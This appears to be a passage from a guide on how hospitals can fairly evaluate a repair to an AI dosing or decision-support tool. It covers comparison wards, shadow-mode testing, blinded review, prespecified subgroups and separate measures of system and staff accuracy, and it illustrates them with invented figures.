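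Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one accepted case in 500, a sample of 200 has only a 33% chance of containing at least one example. A report from a staff member who notices the fault is more useful here, so sampling cannot replace reports. A hospital can also sample extra cases from groups in which an error would be especially harmful, provided it excludes them from the estimate for all cases or weights them correctly.

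### A fair before-and-after test

If the hospital repairs its dosing tool and sees fewer wrong doses the following month, it has to rule out other explanations before crediting the repair. It may have gained more experienced pharmacists or received fewer transferred patients. People also tend to notice problems when they are at their worst, and some then subside without any repair. The problem with the Mayo Clinic's isolation alert, for example, could have eased by itself as nurses got used to the new masking policy.

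#### A comparison group

The best protection is to have some wards, preferably chosen at random, keep the old version and the manual check for the same period. Both groups then experience the same new staff, seasons and policies. The table gives invented results from a review of 2,000 dosing decisions in each group, 1,000 from before the repair and 1,000 from after it.

| | Dose too high, before | Dose too high, after | Needless delay, before | Needless delay, after |
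|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with the repaired tool | 40 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Wards with the old tool | 40 | 32 | 10 | 10 |

Excessive doses fell by 25 on the wards with the repaired tool and by 8 on the other wards, so about 17 of the 25 can be attributed to the repair. Needless delays rose by 15 on the wards with the repair and did not change elsewhere.

The repair prevented about 17 excessive doses but added about 15 delays. That is worthwhile if an excessive dose of gentamicin usually does more harm than a short wait, but not for patients who urgently need the antibiotic. If the hospital had counted only excessive doses, the repair would have looked like a complete success. If it had counted all errors together, it would have seen a fall from 50 to 40 with the repair and from 50 to 42 without it, and might have concluded that the repair did almost nothing.

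These figures could still mislead because chance affects all of them. The 95% interval for the effect on excessive doses runs from about 39 fewer per 1,000 to five more. To reduce this uncertainty, the hospital could review more cases or concentrate on transferred patients, among whom the original fault was common. If it concentrated on transferred patients, it would still need a smaller sample of other patients to detect new errors.

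Keeping the groups separate takes care, because a real effect tends to look smaller when the tool also influences the comparison group. In the Penda trial, clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool.

If a hospital cannot divide its wards between the old and repaired versions, it can run the repaired version in shadow mode for a few weeks, with its recommendations hidden from staff while they keep using the old one. The hospital can then compare the two versions' recommendations for the same patients without putting them at risk. Because staff don't see the new recommendations during this test, the hospital still has to measure their decisions after the release to learn how they respond.

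#### Independent review

The people who designed the repair should not judge the decisions. Those who do should not know which version was in use or whether a case comes from before or after the change, so somebody has to remove dates and version numbers from the records first.

Reviewers need written definitions of an error and a few worked examples. Two reviewers should independently rate some of the cases, as physicians did for about a quarter of the sample at Penda. If the reviewers often disagree, the hospital should improve the definitions before it relies on the results.

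#### Results by patient and case group

An average can hide a group for whom the repair made things worse. If most of the 15 extra delays occurred in the emergency department, the hospital might turn off the age limit there and require a rapid blood test instead. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (Douthit, Musser and colleagues, 2020), for example, compared the 19 weeks before and after a change in an alert's format, and assessed separately for each clinic whether staff completed the task.

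The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results, because in a long enough list some group will seem to do badly by chance. Obvious choices are the patients whose cases led to the reports, patients who resemble them but do not have the problem, and groups that the system has served poorly before. A test of a repair to the Allegheny score, for example, would need separate results for families with many earlier reports, because a supervisor had already noticed that they tended to receive high scores.

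#### Measuring the system and the staff separately

Reviewers should record whether the AI's recommendation was right and whether the final decision was right. A repair may make the system more accurate while staff become less attentive, and reviewers could not detect either change from the final error rate alone.

Override precision may also fall after a successful repair. When the system's error rate drops from 10% to 5% in the example above, the precision of the first team's overrides drops from 57% to 39% because there are fewer errors left to catch. The team is still just as good at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but a manager who saw only the lower figure might wrongly blame the staff for the drop.

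The number of reports is an even weaker measure of reliability, because it may fall either when the fault is gone or when staff give up on reporting it. A hospital can tell which by repeating the random check of accepted cases, for instance every three months and after every update.

Before the release, the hospital should also write down which results would make it withdraw the repair, such as any serious injury from a delayed dose or more than 30 needless delays per 1,000 decisions. The people who built the repair will find it harder to agree on a limit once they have seen the figures.
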